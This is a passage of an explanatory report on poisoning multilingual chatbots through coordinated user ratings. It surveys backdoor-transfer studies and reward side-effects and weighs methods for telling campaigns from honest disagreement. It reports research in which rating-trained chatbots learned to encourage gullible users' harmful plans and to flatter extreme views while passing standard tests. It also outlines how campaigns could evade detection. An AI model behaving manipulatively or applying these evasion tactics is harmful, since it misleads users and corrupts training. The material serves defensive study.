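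The example assumes that every rating reaches training. If a filter for near-duplicate prompts removed nine in ten of the campaign's ratings but kept all the honest ones, the campaign would supply only 2% of the small language's ratings. It would still supply 67% of the ratings about the dispute (100 of 150).

The calculation also treats the dispute as separate from other topics, but honest ratings on the region's history would probably affect the same answers. If 500 such ratings each had half the effect of a rating on the dispute itself, the campaign's effective share on the topic would fall from 95% to 77%. However, some honest users may agree with the campaign, so not all of their ratings should be counted as opposition.

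The 200 people would also have to work to get the right answers to rate. If the chatbot gave the slanted version one time in ten, each person would have to ask about 50 questions to find five answers to approve. They could save effort by clicking thumbs-down on the other answers, but that wouldn't necessarily push the chatbot towards the version they wanted.

Finally, the company may not rely much on user ratings. If it also scores answers for helpfulness and safety, as Meta did, those scores would limit a campaign only if the slanted answer scored lower. A polite, well-written answer that uses one country's place names might score as highly on both as one that uses the other country's, and even a lightly weighted user rating could then determine which one ranks higher.

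## Does poison given in one language stay in that language?

Poison given in one language sometimes spreads to others, but researchers can't yet predict when it will. Some have planted a behaviour in one or two languages and found it in nearly every other language they tested, while others using similar methods found it almost nowhere else. Experiments with preference data mostly show changes spreading, at least between widely spoken languages, but none of them used ratings from real chatbot users.

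Either result could suit an attacker. If a campaign in Estonian changed only the answers in Estonian, it would still reach its intended audience. If the change spread to other languages, a few hundred people could affect what users worldwide are told about a dispute, though many more users could notice.

### Why a preference can cross between languages

A multilingual chatbot normally uses the same parameters for every language, so what it learns in one language can improve its behaviour in others. This is called cross-lingual transfer, and it can also spread unwanted behaviour.

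Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, examined the neurons in mGPT, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. Neurons are small units that each respond to certain patterns in the text. Of 196,608 neurons, the team identified 36 that contributed to abusive output, and some of these promoted words with related meanings in several languages at once. When the team turned all 36 down, the average toxicity score of the model's text across 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032.

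If a model's account of a border dispute also depends on neurons shared across languages, approving a slanted answer in Estonian would affect what the model writes about the dispute in English.

But some parts of a model are specific to particular languages, according to earlier research cited in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), and a preference stored in those parts might never reach other languages. The links between languages also vary in strength. Li, Yong and Bach measured these links in mGPT by testing how well its internal representations matched sentences with their English translations. The better the match, the more a change made in English carried over (a correlation of 0.73). The change carried over least to Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in mGPT's original training.

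If people approve a slanted account in Estonian, the model could learn to give that account in every language or only in Estonian, and the ratings fit both lessons equally well. Users who rated the same account down in other languages would teach the model to limit it to Estonian, but there may be few of them.

### Three conflicting studies of backdoors

Most research on this question has studied backdoors, which attackers plant by adding prompts and ready-made answers to a model's training examples. People who only rate the model's answers can't add such examples.

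In *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported the most alarming results. They added the sentence "I like this topic." to some prompts and replaced the answers with hate speech, a refusal or text containing the name of a defunct airline. They then translated the sentence into other languages and checked whether it triggered the same behaviour. Several versions of the attack worked more than 90% of the time in over seven of the 12 languages tested, although the team had poisoned data in only one or two.

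Their main model was BLOOM, an open model with 7.1 billion parameters. When they poisoned its Spanish and Indonesian examples, the airline's name appeared in at least 97% of triggered answers in English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Chinese. It appeared in at most 2% in German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai, which the team says were missing from BLOOM's original training text.

Planted answers spread to other languages more often when they were in English. After the same two languages were poisoned, BLOOM gave an English refusal to 82% of Russian prompts containing the trigger, but a Russian refusal to only 32%. A political slant would usually have to appear in the user's own language, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how well it would spread.

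An ordinary topic also worked as the backdoor's trigger, not just an odd sentence. When the team poisoned French examples about sports or Barack Obama, GPT-4o refused nearly all prompts on the same subject in every language tested. This makes it more plausible that the name of a disputed region could act as a trigger.

Beniwal, Panda and Singh (2025), in *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, got much more varied results. They trained three models to judge how toxic a sentence was, and taught them to call harmless sentences toxic if they contained the meaningless word "cf". They poisoned one of six languages at a time. With 800 poisoned examples, the trick worked in the other five languages 66% of the time on average for Google's Gemma, 11% for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 1% for Aya Expanse. (The paper's own averages are higher because they include the poisoned language.)

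Adding more poison sometimes reduced the spread. With 1,000 examples instead of 800, Gemma's average in the other languages fell from 66% to 14%, and almost all of that 14% came from the model poisoned in Portuguese. The training settings may partly explain the drop, since the team searched over several learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found no transfer in a replication reported in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. They tried to make three small models mention McDonald's by poisoning either English or Chinese. The success rate was 0% in all 24 combinations of model, poisoned language, tested language and method of writing the poison.

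This evidence is weaker than it looks, because in one of the models the English poison worked on at most 1% of English prompts, so there was hardly any effect to spread. The Chinese result is more informative, since Chinese poison worked much better in Chinese and still didn't spread to English or French. The team also used only 200 poisoned examples in each poisoned language, compared with 1,000 in the main experiments by He and colleagues.

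| Study | Model | Poisoned language | Success in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | BLOOM, 7.1 billion parameters | Spanish and Indonesian together | 97–99.8% in five languages, 0–2% in five others (airline name) |
| He and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Chinese | 88.7% on average (refusals)* |
| He and colleagues | GPT-4o | French or Chinese | 99.5% or 99.7% on average (refusals)* |
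| Beniwal and colleagues | Gemma, 7 billion | Each of six in turn | 66% on average with 800 examples, 14% with 1,000 |
| Beniwal and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Each of six in turn | 11% on average with 800 examples |
| Beniwal and colleagues | Aya Expanse, 8 billion | Each of six in turn | 1% on average with 800 examples |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | Two Llama models and one Qwen model, 1–4 billion | English or Chinese | 0% in all 24 tests |

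*These averages cover 12 languages, including the poisoned one.

### Does model size explain the difference?

Li, Liu and colleagues think their models may have been too small to connect languages well, and some evidence supports this. In tests of four sizes of BLOOM by He and colleagues, the larger versions were more vulnerable. For refusals in the user's own language, the average success rate was almost twice as high in the largest version as in the smallest, which has 560 million parameters. Transfer also rose sharply between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the more capable GPT-4o. Poisoning Thai affected other languages 3.7% of the time in the older model and 95% in the newer one.

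Size can't be the whole explanation, though. The three models that Beniwal and colleagues compared were almost the same size, yet their results ranged from 1% to 66%. A separate study by He and colleagues found a similar gap. Three kinds of attack succeeded 95% of the time on average against Gemma, but two of them averaged below 12% against the slightly larger Llama 3. Part of this gap arose because the test counted only English answers, while Llama 3 tended to produce the planted behaviour in the user's language.

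A model's skill in many languages doesn't fully explain how much poison transfers between them either. Aya Expanse was built for multilingual use, but it had the least transfer of the three models Beniwal and colleagues tested.

The training data probably also matters. He and colleagues trained the two OpenAI models only on examples in the poisoned language, a fifth of them poisoned. Neither model saw clean examples in other languages during that training, so nothing taught it to limit the behaviour to French or Chinese. A company that trained on ratings from every language would give its model more evidence that the behaviour applies to only one of them, at least on subjects that people elsewhere also rated.

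Today's leading chatbots are far more capable than GPT-4o. If capability mattered most in these experiments, a company should expect poison to spread from one language to others. But the exceptions are large enough that the company would need to test its own model.

### Evidence from training on preferences

Studies of preference training are closer to what a ratings campaign would do, and their results agree better. Li, Yong and Bach used DPO to train several models on 24,576 pairs of English texts, each pairing a preferred harmless text with a rejected toxic one. They gave the models prompts designed to provoke abuse in 17 languages and collected 25 continuations of each. After training, the share of prompts for which mGPT produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

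mGPT has 1.3 billion parameters, fewer than two of the three models in the 2026 replication that found no transfer. Larger models changed less. For Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, the figure fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The team thinks the larger models changed less because it trained them through adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. An older Aya model also changed considerably, from 56.8% to 23.2%, although backdoors hardly spread in its successor. A broad habit such as avoiding abuse may transfer between languages more easily than a response to one meaningless word.

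Some kinds of safety training transfer less well between languages. Li, Yong and Bach cite earlier studies in which training a model in one language to refuse malicious requests had only a limited effect in others.

*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) measured general quality instead of toxicity. The team gave an Aya model further preference training, and GPT-4 Turbo compared its answers with the original model's. After training on English alone, the new model won 46.3% of comparisons in languages missing from the training data. The team counts this as an improvement, which is possible below 50% because the judge could declare ties. Spreading the same number of training prompts across five languages raised the win rate to as much as 54.9%.

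They also found more transfer between languages with RLHF, using a reward model, than with DPO. In languages missing from the training data, RLHF's win rate was up to 8.3 percentage points higher. Many companies use reward models, so experiments with DPO may understate how far a change would spread in their products. A reward model that learned from Estonian ratings could also carry a slant into other languages if it scored answers in all of them.

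The study closest to a political campaign is *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025). It asked models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting advice websites. The six most consistent models differed little in their opinions between languages, although their answers in German, Spanish and Italian were somewhat more favourable to environmental protection than their answers in English.

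The team then used DPO and English party manifestos to push two of the models to the left or right. The models' opinions moved almost equally in all five languages. These are large, closely connected languages, and the team controlled the whole dataset, whereas a real attacker's ratings would be mixed with honest ones. Still, the experiment shows that political preferences learned in one language can change answers in others without any trigger word.

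*Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) found significant differences in the political stances that models expressed across more than 30 languages, which gives some reason to doubt that poison given in one language always spreads to others. But translation and cultural framing can affect how a stance comes across, and a model might answer differently in two languages even if new training in one would shift its answers in both.

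Most of this evidence comes from poison given in English. The worrying case is poison given in a small language, and it is less certain that this spreads to other languages. When Beniwal and colleagues poisoned Gemma with 800 Hindi examples, the attack worked on 86.6% of Hindi sentences but on no more than 1.8% in any other language tested. With 800 English examples, it worked at least 82% of the time in all five other languages.

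In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) found much more transfer from smaller languages when they trained nine models on reasoning puzzles with answers that software could check. Training only in Swahili improved scores by 32.2 percentage points on Swahili puzzles and 20.4 points on English puzzles, compared with 25.9 points on English puzzles from training in English. However, the team rewarded these models for reasoning in English whatever the language of the puzzle, which probably helped, and skill at puzzles is very different from an opinion. Some models also became much worse at other tasks in languages they hadn't been trained on, so training in one language can have unintended effects in others.

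### OpenAI's goblins

In one deployed product, a reward affected behavior outside the setting it was meant for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors.

The company first investigated in November 2025, when users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed several mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Since the launch, the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52%. The increases didn't seem especially serious at the time.

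The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. One of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as common per response in Nerdy as elsewhere.

The instructions explained only part of this. For the same tasks, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers that didn't. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style had the unintended effect of favouring the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

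OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature mentions increased in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. Mentions could still be much rarer in those answers. If they doubled from 10% to 20% of Nerdy answers, for example, they might double from 0.1% to 0.2% of the others.

The company also says the habit could reinforce itself, because the reward made creature metaphors more common in the model's answers, and some of those answers were then used for further training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

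OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress such mentions.

The case is only an analogy for a regional ratings campaign. There was no attacker, and the reward came from OpenAI's own training system instead of users' ratings. The habit spread between personalities rather than languages, and a verbal tic is simpler to learn than one side of a territorial dispute. But the case shows that a reward applied to only a small part of a product can affect the rest. It also shows that removing the original source may not end the habit once the model's own answers have entered later training data. A slant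 learned from Estonian ratings could persist in the same way if the company reused the model's Estonian answers for training, or translated them for use in other languages.

### When only one group sees the change

A change may instead stay within one group, where a company's general tests are likely to miss it. Suppose a company tests a new model on 10,000 prompts, 20 of them in Estonian. If bad answers to those 20 rise from two to 12, more than half of the Estonian answers are bad, but the overall failure rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Testing each language separately would help the company catch such changes.

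Simulated-user experiments by Williams and Carroll show how ratings can teach a model to treat one group differently. In one, a chatbot acted as a therapist for people who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's answers. Background notes described some users as gullible or dependent on the therapist and others as independent. The gullible users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged them.

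The team then used KTO to train the chatbot on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, and repeated this over several rounds. The chatbot singled out the gullible users even when they were only 2% of all users, and treated them almost as badly as when they made up a much larger share. In their summary, Williams and Carroll suggest that the number of conversations with gullible users matters more than their share, because the model only needs enough examples to recognise the group.

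Standard tests for flattery and toxicity didn't reveal the change. When 2% of users were gullible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. The tests didn't include the cues that set off the harmful behaviour, much as a test in English wouldn't include the cues in an Estonian conversation.

A language would be an easier cue to learn than gullibility, because it is present in every prompt. Williams and Carroll found that the exact description of the vulnerable users did not matter, and they expect a model with enough data could pick up on any consistent difference between groups. In another experiment, the chatbot inferred users' political opinions from how they phrased their questions, and learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

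This could also make a campaign fail. If 200 nationalists used similar slogans in their questions, the chatbot might learn to give the slanted account only to people who wrote like them. They would see the answers they wanted, while other Estonian speakers would see no change. To influence everyone, the campaigners would need to ask about the dispute the way ordinary users do.

The comparison is limited because all the users in the experiments were simulated, and they rewarded answers they liked without trying to change what anyone else saw. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters, so the results show what ratings can do but not how often it happens in commercial chatbots.

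### One shared model or separate local versions?

A company could try to stop poison from spreading by training a separate adapter for each language or country. Estonian ratings would then change only the Estonian adapter, and answers in Finnish or English would stay the same. If the company discovered a poisoning campaign, it could restore an earlier Estonian adapter without withdrawing the model elsewhere.

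However, the Estonian adapter would be much easier to poison. In the earlier example, 200 campaigners supplied 0.01% of all the company's ratings but 17% of those in their own language. If the company trained each language separately, the campaigners' influence would depend on the 17%, just as Steam's separate review scores give a small group more influence over the score in its own language. People who discuss the same dispute in other languages could no longer help to balance the campaign. Williams and Carroll expected adapters for individual users to make targeted manipulation worse, and adapters for small languages might do the same to a lesser degree.

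Keeping languages separate also loses some of the benefits of learning across them. Dang and colleagues found that preference data from several languages improved answers even in languages that had none. Speakers of small languages have the most to gain from this, because their languages have the fewest ratings.

A shared model disadvantages these users even when nobody attacks it. *CAPO* (2025) warns that methods for transferring preferences between languages often carry over biases from the source language, which is typically English. Weeber and colleagues likewise concluded that it is difficult to make one multilingual model reflect the politics and culture of different societies. A local version could fit its users better, but their ratings would need more influence over it, which would also give more influence to ratings from a poisoning campaign.

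Companies can combine the two approaches. OpenAI plans to adapt a global model to individual countries instead of building a model for each from scratch. If it trained a local adapter on ratings, it would struggle to follow its rule that localisation may change the tone but not the facts. A thumbs-down on an answer about a border dispute doesn't show whether the user disliked the tone or the facts.

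## How can a campaign be told from honest disagreement?

Software can find accounts that look fake or seem to act together, though it makes mistakes. It can't determine whether what the people behind those accounts want is acceptable, which is often the harder problem.

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about a border dispute in a language with few speakers, and 70% of the people who rate its answers prefer the version that favours their own country. An organised group might be supplying most of those ratings, or most people in that country might believe that version. The company can't tell which by looking up the right answer, because the two countries' governments and historians may disagree about what it is.

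### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A company investigating suspicious ratings needs to know whether the raters are real, separate people, whether they are acting together, and whether what they want is acceptable. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others, as some cases from earlier sections show. The language society in the table is hypothetical.

| Case | Real, separate people? | Acting together? | Is what they want acceptable? |
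|---|---|---|---|
| Fake trends in Turkey | No, a few operators controlled the accounts | Yes | Sometimes; many were appeals for jobs |
| Armenian students raising the score of *The Promise* | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether they had seen the film |
| Users who praise a chatbot for harmful answers | Yes | No | No |
| A language society whose members mark down bad grammar | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Liu and colleagues found that many of the Chatbot Arena users who praised harmful answers were attempting jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety rules. They praised the model to encourage it to go further. Anyone searching for fake or coordinated accounts would have no reason to flag a person doing this alone.

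There is nothing wrong with organising people to give feedback. For example, the French government asks visitors to the home page of compar:IA, its site for comparing chatbots, to help it reach 300,000 votes.

A community that sincerely prefers a slanted answer isn't poisoning the model, even if the model ends up giving the same answer as it would after an attack. The two cases call for different remedies. A company can justifiably discard ratings from fake accounts, but if real people sincerely want a false answer, it has to decide how much ratings should influence the model on that subject.

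### The story about Croatian

According to one story, a GPT model stopped using Croatian because Croatian users gave more thumbs-down than other people. *Lost in Translation*, an article by the translation company Ciklopea, calls it "a popular story from the AI community" but gives no source, date or model version. There seems to be no public first-hand account from OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, so the story is an anecdote.

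Negative feedback could plausibly lead a model to answer Croatian questions in English. If nearly all of its answers to those questions are in Croatian, and most of them get a thumbs-down, training makes those answers less likely. Other answers then become more likely, and some of those might be in English.

If this did happen, a search for attackers would have found none, because the users were real, weren't acting together and presumably wanted better Croatian. They may also have had good reason to complain. One of Ciklopea's examples of bad AI output is a Croatian sentence with a word in Cyrillic, although Croatian uses the Latin alphabet.

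### Correcting for harsh raters

The usual way to correct for differences in harshness is to subtract each rater's average from their ratings, with a thumbs-up scored as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0. If Ana approves 30% of the answers she rates, her thumbs-up counts as 1 − 0.3, or +0.7, and her thumbs-down as −0.3. If Ben approves 90%, his count as +0.1 and −0.9. Ana's thumbs-up counts for more than Ben's because her approval is rarer and so more informative.

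This also weakens a crude campaign. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to five answers about a border dispute and rates nothing else has an average of 1, so each of those ratings counts as zero. But so does each rating from an honest newcomer who liked five answers.

To avoid ignoring newcomers, the company could start everyone off with ten imaginary ratings at the average for all users, say 70% approval. After five real thumbs-up, the campaigner's average is 12 out of 15, or 80%, and each thumbs-up counts as +0.2. If the campaigner also gave five thumbs-down on cooking questions, the average would fall to 60% and each thumbs-up would count twice as much, +0.4. A campaigner who understood the correction could get around some of it with little effort.

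The correction has a worse flaw in the Croatian case, because adjusting for the low average rating from Croatian users as a group would also erase the evidence that the Croatian answers were bad. People who use the chatbot in both English and Croatian could help show whether the answers are worse or the raters are harsher. If they approve 80% of English answers and 40% of Croatian ones, the Croatian answers are probably worse, whereas 40% in both languages would suggest harsh raters. A small language may have few such users, though, and their tastes may differ from those of people who speak only Croatian.

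### Did French voters favour a French model?

compar:IA published its first ranking in November 2025, with Mistral Medium 3.1, from the French company Mistral, in first place. Two Google models came next, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet was outside the top ten. A French government site on which mostly French-speaking voters put a French model first was bound to raise suspicions of national favouritism.

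The French AI school aivancity argued that the results reflected language and cultural identity rather than a scientific comparison, and that training on French text gave Mistral's models an advantage. The school had an interest in saying so, because the same article recommends aivancity's own ranking as more reliable.

Visitors learn the models' names only after choosing an answer, which is the best argument against the idea that they favour Mistral out of patriotism. To do so, a voter would have to recognise Mistral's style. Research on vote rigging at Chatbot Arena showed that this is possible, but most visitors probably wouldn't bother.

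Someone who posted the ranking on Hacker News, a technology forum, offered a different explanation, which is preserved on frontpage, a mirror of the forum. This person, apparently a member of the compar:IA team, wrote that most questions on compar:IA aren't about code and that the ranking doesn't control for style, which would mean estimating how much features such as length and formatting sway voters and removing that effect from the scores. Termignon and colleagues, who run compar:IA, acknowledge that voters may favour answers that are longer, more confident or more conversational, or that have more emojis, even when the information is no better.

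compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* also states that the ranking isn't an official recommendation and reflects what users like, not whether the answers are true. That is a fair reply to the charge that the ranking is unscientific, but it doesn't explain why voters liked Mistral.

The team does have links with Mistral. Termignon and colleagues thank one of its researchers for advice, but they also thank people at Google and Meta, and Google and Microsoft supplied free computing when the site started. The votes and the code for reproducing the ranking are public, so outsiders can check the calculation.

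The site has no accounts, only short-term session identifiers, and it collects no information on voters' age, job or location. The team says it therefore can't tell whether particular groups of users cause the differences between models. It also can't apply the correction for harshness, or most of the methods below, to people who return in a new session.

The votes could still narrow down the explanations. If style explains Mistral's lead, the lead should shrink once the ranking controls for length and formatting. If Mistral writes better French, it should do worse on the roughly 9% of prompts in English. A campaign might show up as a few sessions supplying an unusually large share of Mistral's wins, unless the campaigners kept opening new sessions.

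Neither aivancity nor the compar:IA team reports signs of an organised campaign, and ordinary explanations seem sufficient. A French speaker who prefers an answer because its French is better is giving the feedback the site was built to collect. But compar:IA is expanding to Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania, where there will be fewer votes, so it will take fewer people to change a result.

### Finding accounts that act together

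Social networks have spent years looking for groups of accounts that do the same things at the same time. CopyCatch, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook described in 2013, looked for people selling fake Likes for Facebook pages by searching for groups of users who liked many of the same pages, with each page's Likes falling within a short period.

CopyCatch starts with a few pages and a guess at when the suspicious Likes occurred. It finds the users who liked enough of those pages at about those times, then adjusts the pages and times to fit those users. It repeats these two steps until the group stops changing. One shared Like isn't evidence of coordination, but hundreds of strangers are unlikely to like the same 20 obscure pages in the same few hours by chance.

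SynchroTrap, developed at Duke University and Facebook in 2014, compares accounts in pairs. It counts matching actions, where both accounts did the same thing to the same target at about the same time, and divides by the total number of different actions. If two accounts each gave ten ratings and six match, the similarity is 6/(10 + 10 − 6), or 43%. The system then links similar pairs into larger groups. Two accounts with little in common can end up in the same group if both resemble a third, which helps catch an operator who uses different accounts on different days.

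FRAUDAR, published by a Carnegie Mellon team in 2016, links each account to everything that account has rated. It then looks for a group of accounts and targets with unusually many links between them, regardless of when the ratings were made. It starts with the whole network and repeatedly removes whichever account or target adds least to the density of links. When nothing is left, it selects the group that remained when the density was highest. Links to popular targets count for less, so attackers gain little by also rating things that everybody rates.

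For a chatbot, the targets could be groups of similar prompts. Suppose 4,800 honest users each rate answers in five of 1,000 such groups. That makes 24,000 links among 5,800 users and groups, or about 4.1 links per user or group. If 200 attackers all rate answers in the same 20 groups, they create 4,000 links among only 220 attackers and groups, or 18.2 each, which stands out clearly. If they all rate answers in the same five groups, the figure is only 4.9. A campaign is therefore much harder to find this way when each volunteer rates answers in only a few groups, and by the earlier arithmetic, five ratings each from 200 people could be plenty in a small language.

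Chatbots also make coordination harder to define. Two people who like the same Facebook page have done the same thing, but two people who ask a chatbot about a border dispute will word the question differently and get different answers. The company has to group their ratings by subject before it can look for matches, and this makes everyone who cares about the dispute look somewhat coordinated, even if they acted independently.

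### Copied prompts and sudden bursts

Lazy campaigners paste the same prompt, but others alter it slightly. To find the altered copies, software can convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure the distance between the lists. *A Safe Collaborative Chatbot for Smart Home Assistants* (Chkroun and Azaria, 2021) gives an example on a scale where 0 means the same and 1 means very different. "Do you have hobbies?" is 0.17 from "Are there any hobbies that you enjoy?" but 0.67 from "Any plans for tonight?" A strict distance limit catches only near-copies, but loosening it also flags honest questions on the same subject.

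Typed corrections are harder to analyse because software must first identify them. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for feedback in complete conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Bursts of ratings are easier to measure. If answers about a dispute normally get two ratings a day and 200 arrive in one day, the cause might be a campaign, or it might be news, such as the shooting of a border guard that morning. Patient groups can avoid bursts, as on Steam, by spreading out their ratings. A thousand ratings over a year come to fewer than three a day.

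compar:IA shows how innocent these patterns can be. Teachers use the site in schools and universities, and a national digital-skills platform that has added it to its lessons expects more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026. Thirty students voting in the same half hour, from the same school and on the same topic, would look a lot like a click farm. The site also suggests prompts to visitors. They use these for less than 6% of their queries, but with more than 600,000 prompts in total that could still be tens of thousands of near-copies.

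AI could make campaigns harder to tell from honest disagreement. An operator could have a language model run the accounts, giving each its own writing style, interests and waking hours. The accounts could ask about recipes for months and only occasionally rate answers about the dispute. The Chinese operators who used ChatGPT to write social media posts already varied their text in a similar way. There is no public evidence of anyone doing this with chatbot ratings.

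Such accounts would still have to favour the same answers for the campaign to work. This is the only pattern they can't vary, and honest people who agree with each other show it too.

### Asking users to police a chatbot

Safebot was an early attempt to have a chatbot's users catch the malicious users among them. Like SimSimi, it learned its replies from the people who talked to it. If someone objected to a reply with a phrase such as "Watch your language", Safebot asked what was wrong and removed the reply. If the reply was offensive, Safebot also added it to a list of malicious replies. It did not learn new replies that were closer in meaning to that list than to its ordinary replies.

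Chkroun and Azaria (2018), in *Did I Say Something Wrong?*, first tested Safebot with four people. One of them taught it 52 replies, most of them offensive, and another complained and got some of these replies removed. The last person tried to teach it two more offensive replies, and it rejected one.

Their 2021 study had 192 participants. The first 93 taught a version without this protection. Then 52 others used Safebot and 47 used the unprotected version, with both bots starting from the same replies. Participants found Safebot more interesting and enjoyable, but not less offensive. On a seven-point scale for offensive language, it scored 2.11 and the unprotected bot 1.74, a difference small enough to be chance. Over time, Safebot seemed to become less offensive and the other bot more so. The researchers had invited people to misbehave, but only 16 did, so this was a weak test of an organised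 attack.

Chkroun and Azaria also saw that hostile users could abuse the system by complaining about good replies. To prevent this, they gave each reply a score that rises by one whenever Safebot uses it without a complaint and falls by ten after each complaint. Safebot investigates only when the score reaches zero. Even so, five people acting together could trigger an investigation of a reply that 50 others had accepted. Those five might be vandals or members of a minority that the reply insults.

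One idea proposed for future work is to let people choose whose replies their version of the bot uses, partly because groups with different cultures disagree about what is appropriate. That would avoid some disputes between communities, but it would not help people who disagree within the same community.

### Tracing an answer back to its ratings

Safebot could look up who had taught it any reply. A large language model has no such record, because each rating slightly adjusts parameters that also affect its other answers. Influence functions can be used after training to estimate how an answer would have changed if one rating had been left out.

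Let $\ell$ be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives a slanted answer, so that a larger $\ell$ means a less likely answer. Removing a rating $z$ from a set of $n$ changes $\ell$ by approximately:

$$\Delta\ell \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

- $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the training loss for that rating. It shows which parameters the rating pushed on, and how hard.
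- $\nabla\ell$ is the same thing for the slanted answer, and shows which parameters that answer depends on.
- $H$ describes how steeply the average training loss curves around the finished model. Its inverse, $H^{-1}$, adjusts for the fact that some combinations of parameters move more easily than others.

A positive result means that removing the rating would make the slanted answer less likely, so the rating helped to cause it. The company can calculate this for every rating and see which accounts gave the ratings with the highest results.

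This addresses the concern more directly than a search for suspicious timing, because it measures which ratings changed the answer. But someone must already have noticed the slanted answer, and a large model has too many parameters to calculate $H$ exactly, so developers use approximations. Each rating's effect may also be tiny. If 1,000 campaign ratings each raised $\ell$ by 0.001, together they would make the answer about 2.7 times as likely. Adding up the effects this way also becomes less accurate as the group gets larger.

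An honest rater and a dishonest one can have exactly the same influence on a model if they approve the same answer. Influence functions can show that 1,000 ratings from a small country changed the model's answers about that country's border, but not whether anyone organised the ratings.

### What a detector's mistakes cost

Suppose 5,000 people rate answers in a small language, and 200 of them are attackers. A detector that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 2% of the honest raters would flag 180 attackers and 96 honest raters. More than a third of the people flagged would be honest, because honest raters outnumber attackers 24 to 1.

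The error rate could also be higher in a small community. Its members might read the same few news sites, connect through one mobile network and ask about the same events. A detector tuned to English speakers' habits might then wrongly flag 10% of the community.

| | 2% of honest raters flagged | 10% of honest raters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Honest raters flagged | 96 | 480 |
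| Share of flags that are right | 65% | 27% |
| Attackers among the remaining raters | 0.4% | 0.5% |

A company might use the worse detector anyway because, as the last row shows, with either detector, ignoring everyone flagged cuts the attackers' share of raters from 4% to about half a percent. The two detectors work almost equally well for the company, but the worse one causes it to ignore the ratings of another 384 honest people. If the company suspended flagged accounts instead of ignoring their ratings, those people would also lose access to the chatbot.

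Most communities are probably not under attack at any given time, which lowers the share of flagged people who are attackers. Suppose the company runs the better detector on 50 communities of this size and only one has attackers. The detector flags 100 honest people in each of the other 49. Of the 5,176 people it flags in total, only 180 (3.5%) are attackers.

Counting flags is more useful for deciding whether there is a campaign at all. With an error rate of 2%, the company would expect about 100 flags among 5,000 honest raters, so the 276 in the attacked community would be a strong warning, even though the company couldn't tell from the count which people were guilty. But the company would need to know the detector's normal error rate for that community. If the detector usually flagged 5.5% of honest people there, 276 flags would be ordinary.

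The mistakes are also unlikely to be random, because the honest users who most resemble the attackers are those who care about the dispute and agree with them. Suppose 300 of the honest users rate answers about the dispute and are evenly split, while all 200 attackers back one side. That side then has 70% of the raters. In the worst case, all 96 honest users whom the better detector flags are on that side. After the company removes everyone flagged, the side has 54 honest raters and 20 attackers against 150 opponents, or 33% of the remaining raters.

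Honest opinion was split 50–50, so the campaign had made one side's support look 20 percentage points too high, and the filter then made it look 17 points too low. The company would have protected the model from one group by discarding much of the honest feedback on the same side. The users who gave that honest feedback would probably never find out, because their thumbs-up buttons would still work.

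## What does it help to know who gave a rating?

Knowing who gave a rating helps a company limit fake accounts and remove bad ratings later, but it doesn't stop real people who act together. Rater provenance is what the company knows about where a rating came from: the account, its history, its location and whether it belongs to a distinct person.

Nationalist editors controlled Croatian Wikipedia for about a decade. The core members were real people who wrote Croatian and had edited for years, so they would have passed nearly every check in this table.

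| Check | What it costs an attacker | What it costs honest users | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | Waiting, or buying old accounts | Waiting | New users |
| Payment | A subscription for each account | A subscription | People without the money or a bank card |
| Device and network | Extra phones and rented connections | Puzzles and false alarms | People who share or hide their connection |
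| Location and language | A VPN, and a chatbot to write the language | A test, and some privacy | Emigrants, people evading censorship, weak writers |
| Vouching by trusted members | Winning over one careless or corrupt member | Finding someone to vouch | Newcomers without contacts |
| Proof of a distinct person | Recruiting or renting real people | An identity document or a body scan | People without documents, people who refuse scans |

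### Cheap checks

Account age is easy to check, but attackers can get around the check by keeping accounts in reserve, as the people behind Turkey's fake trends apparently did.

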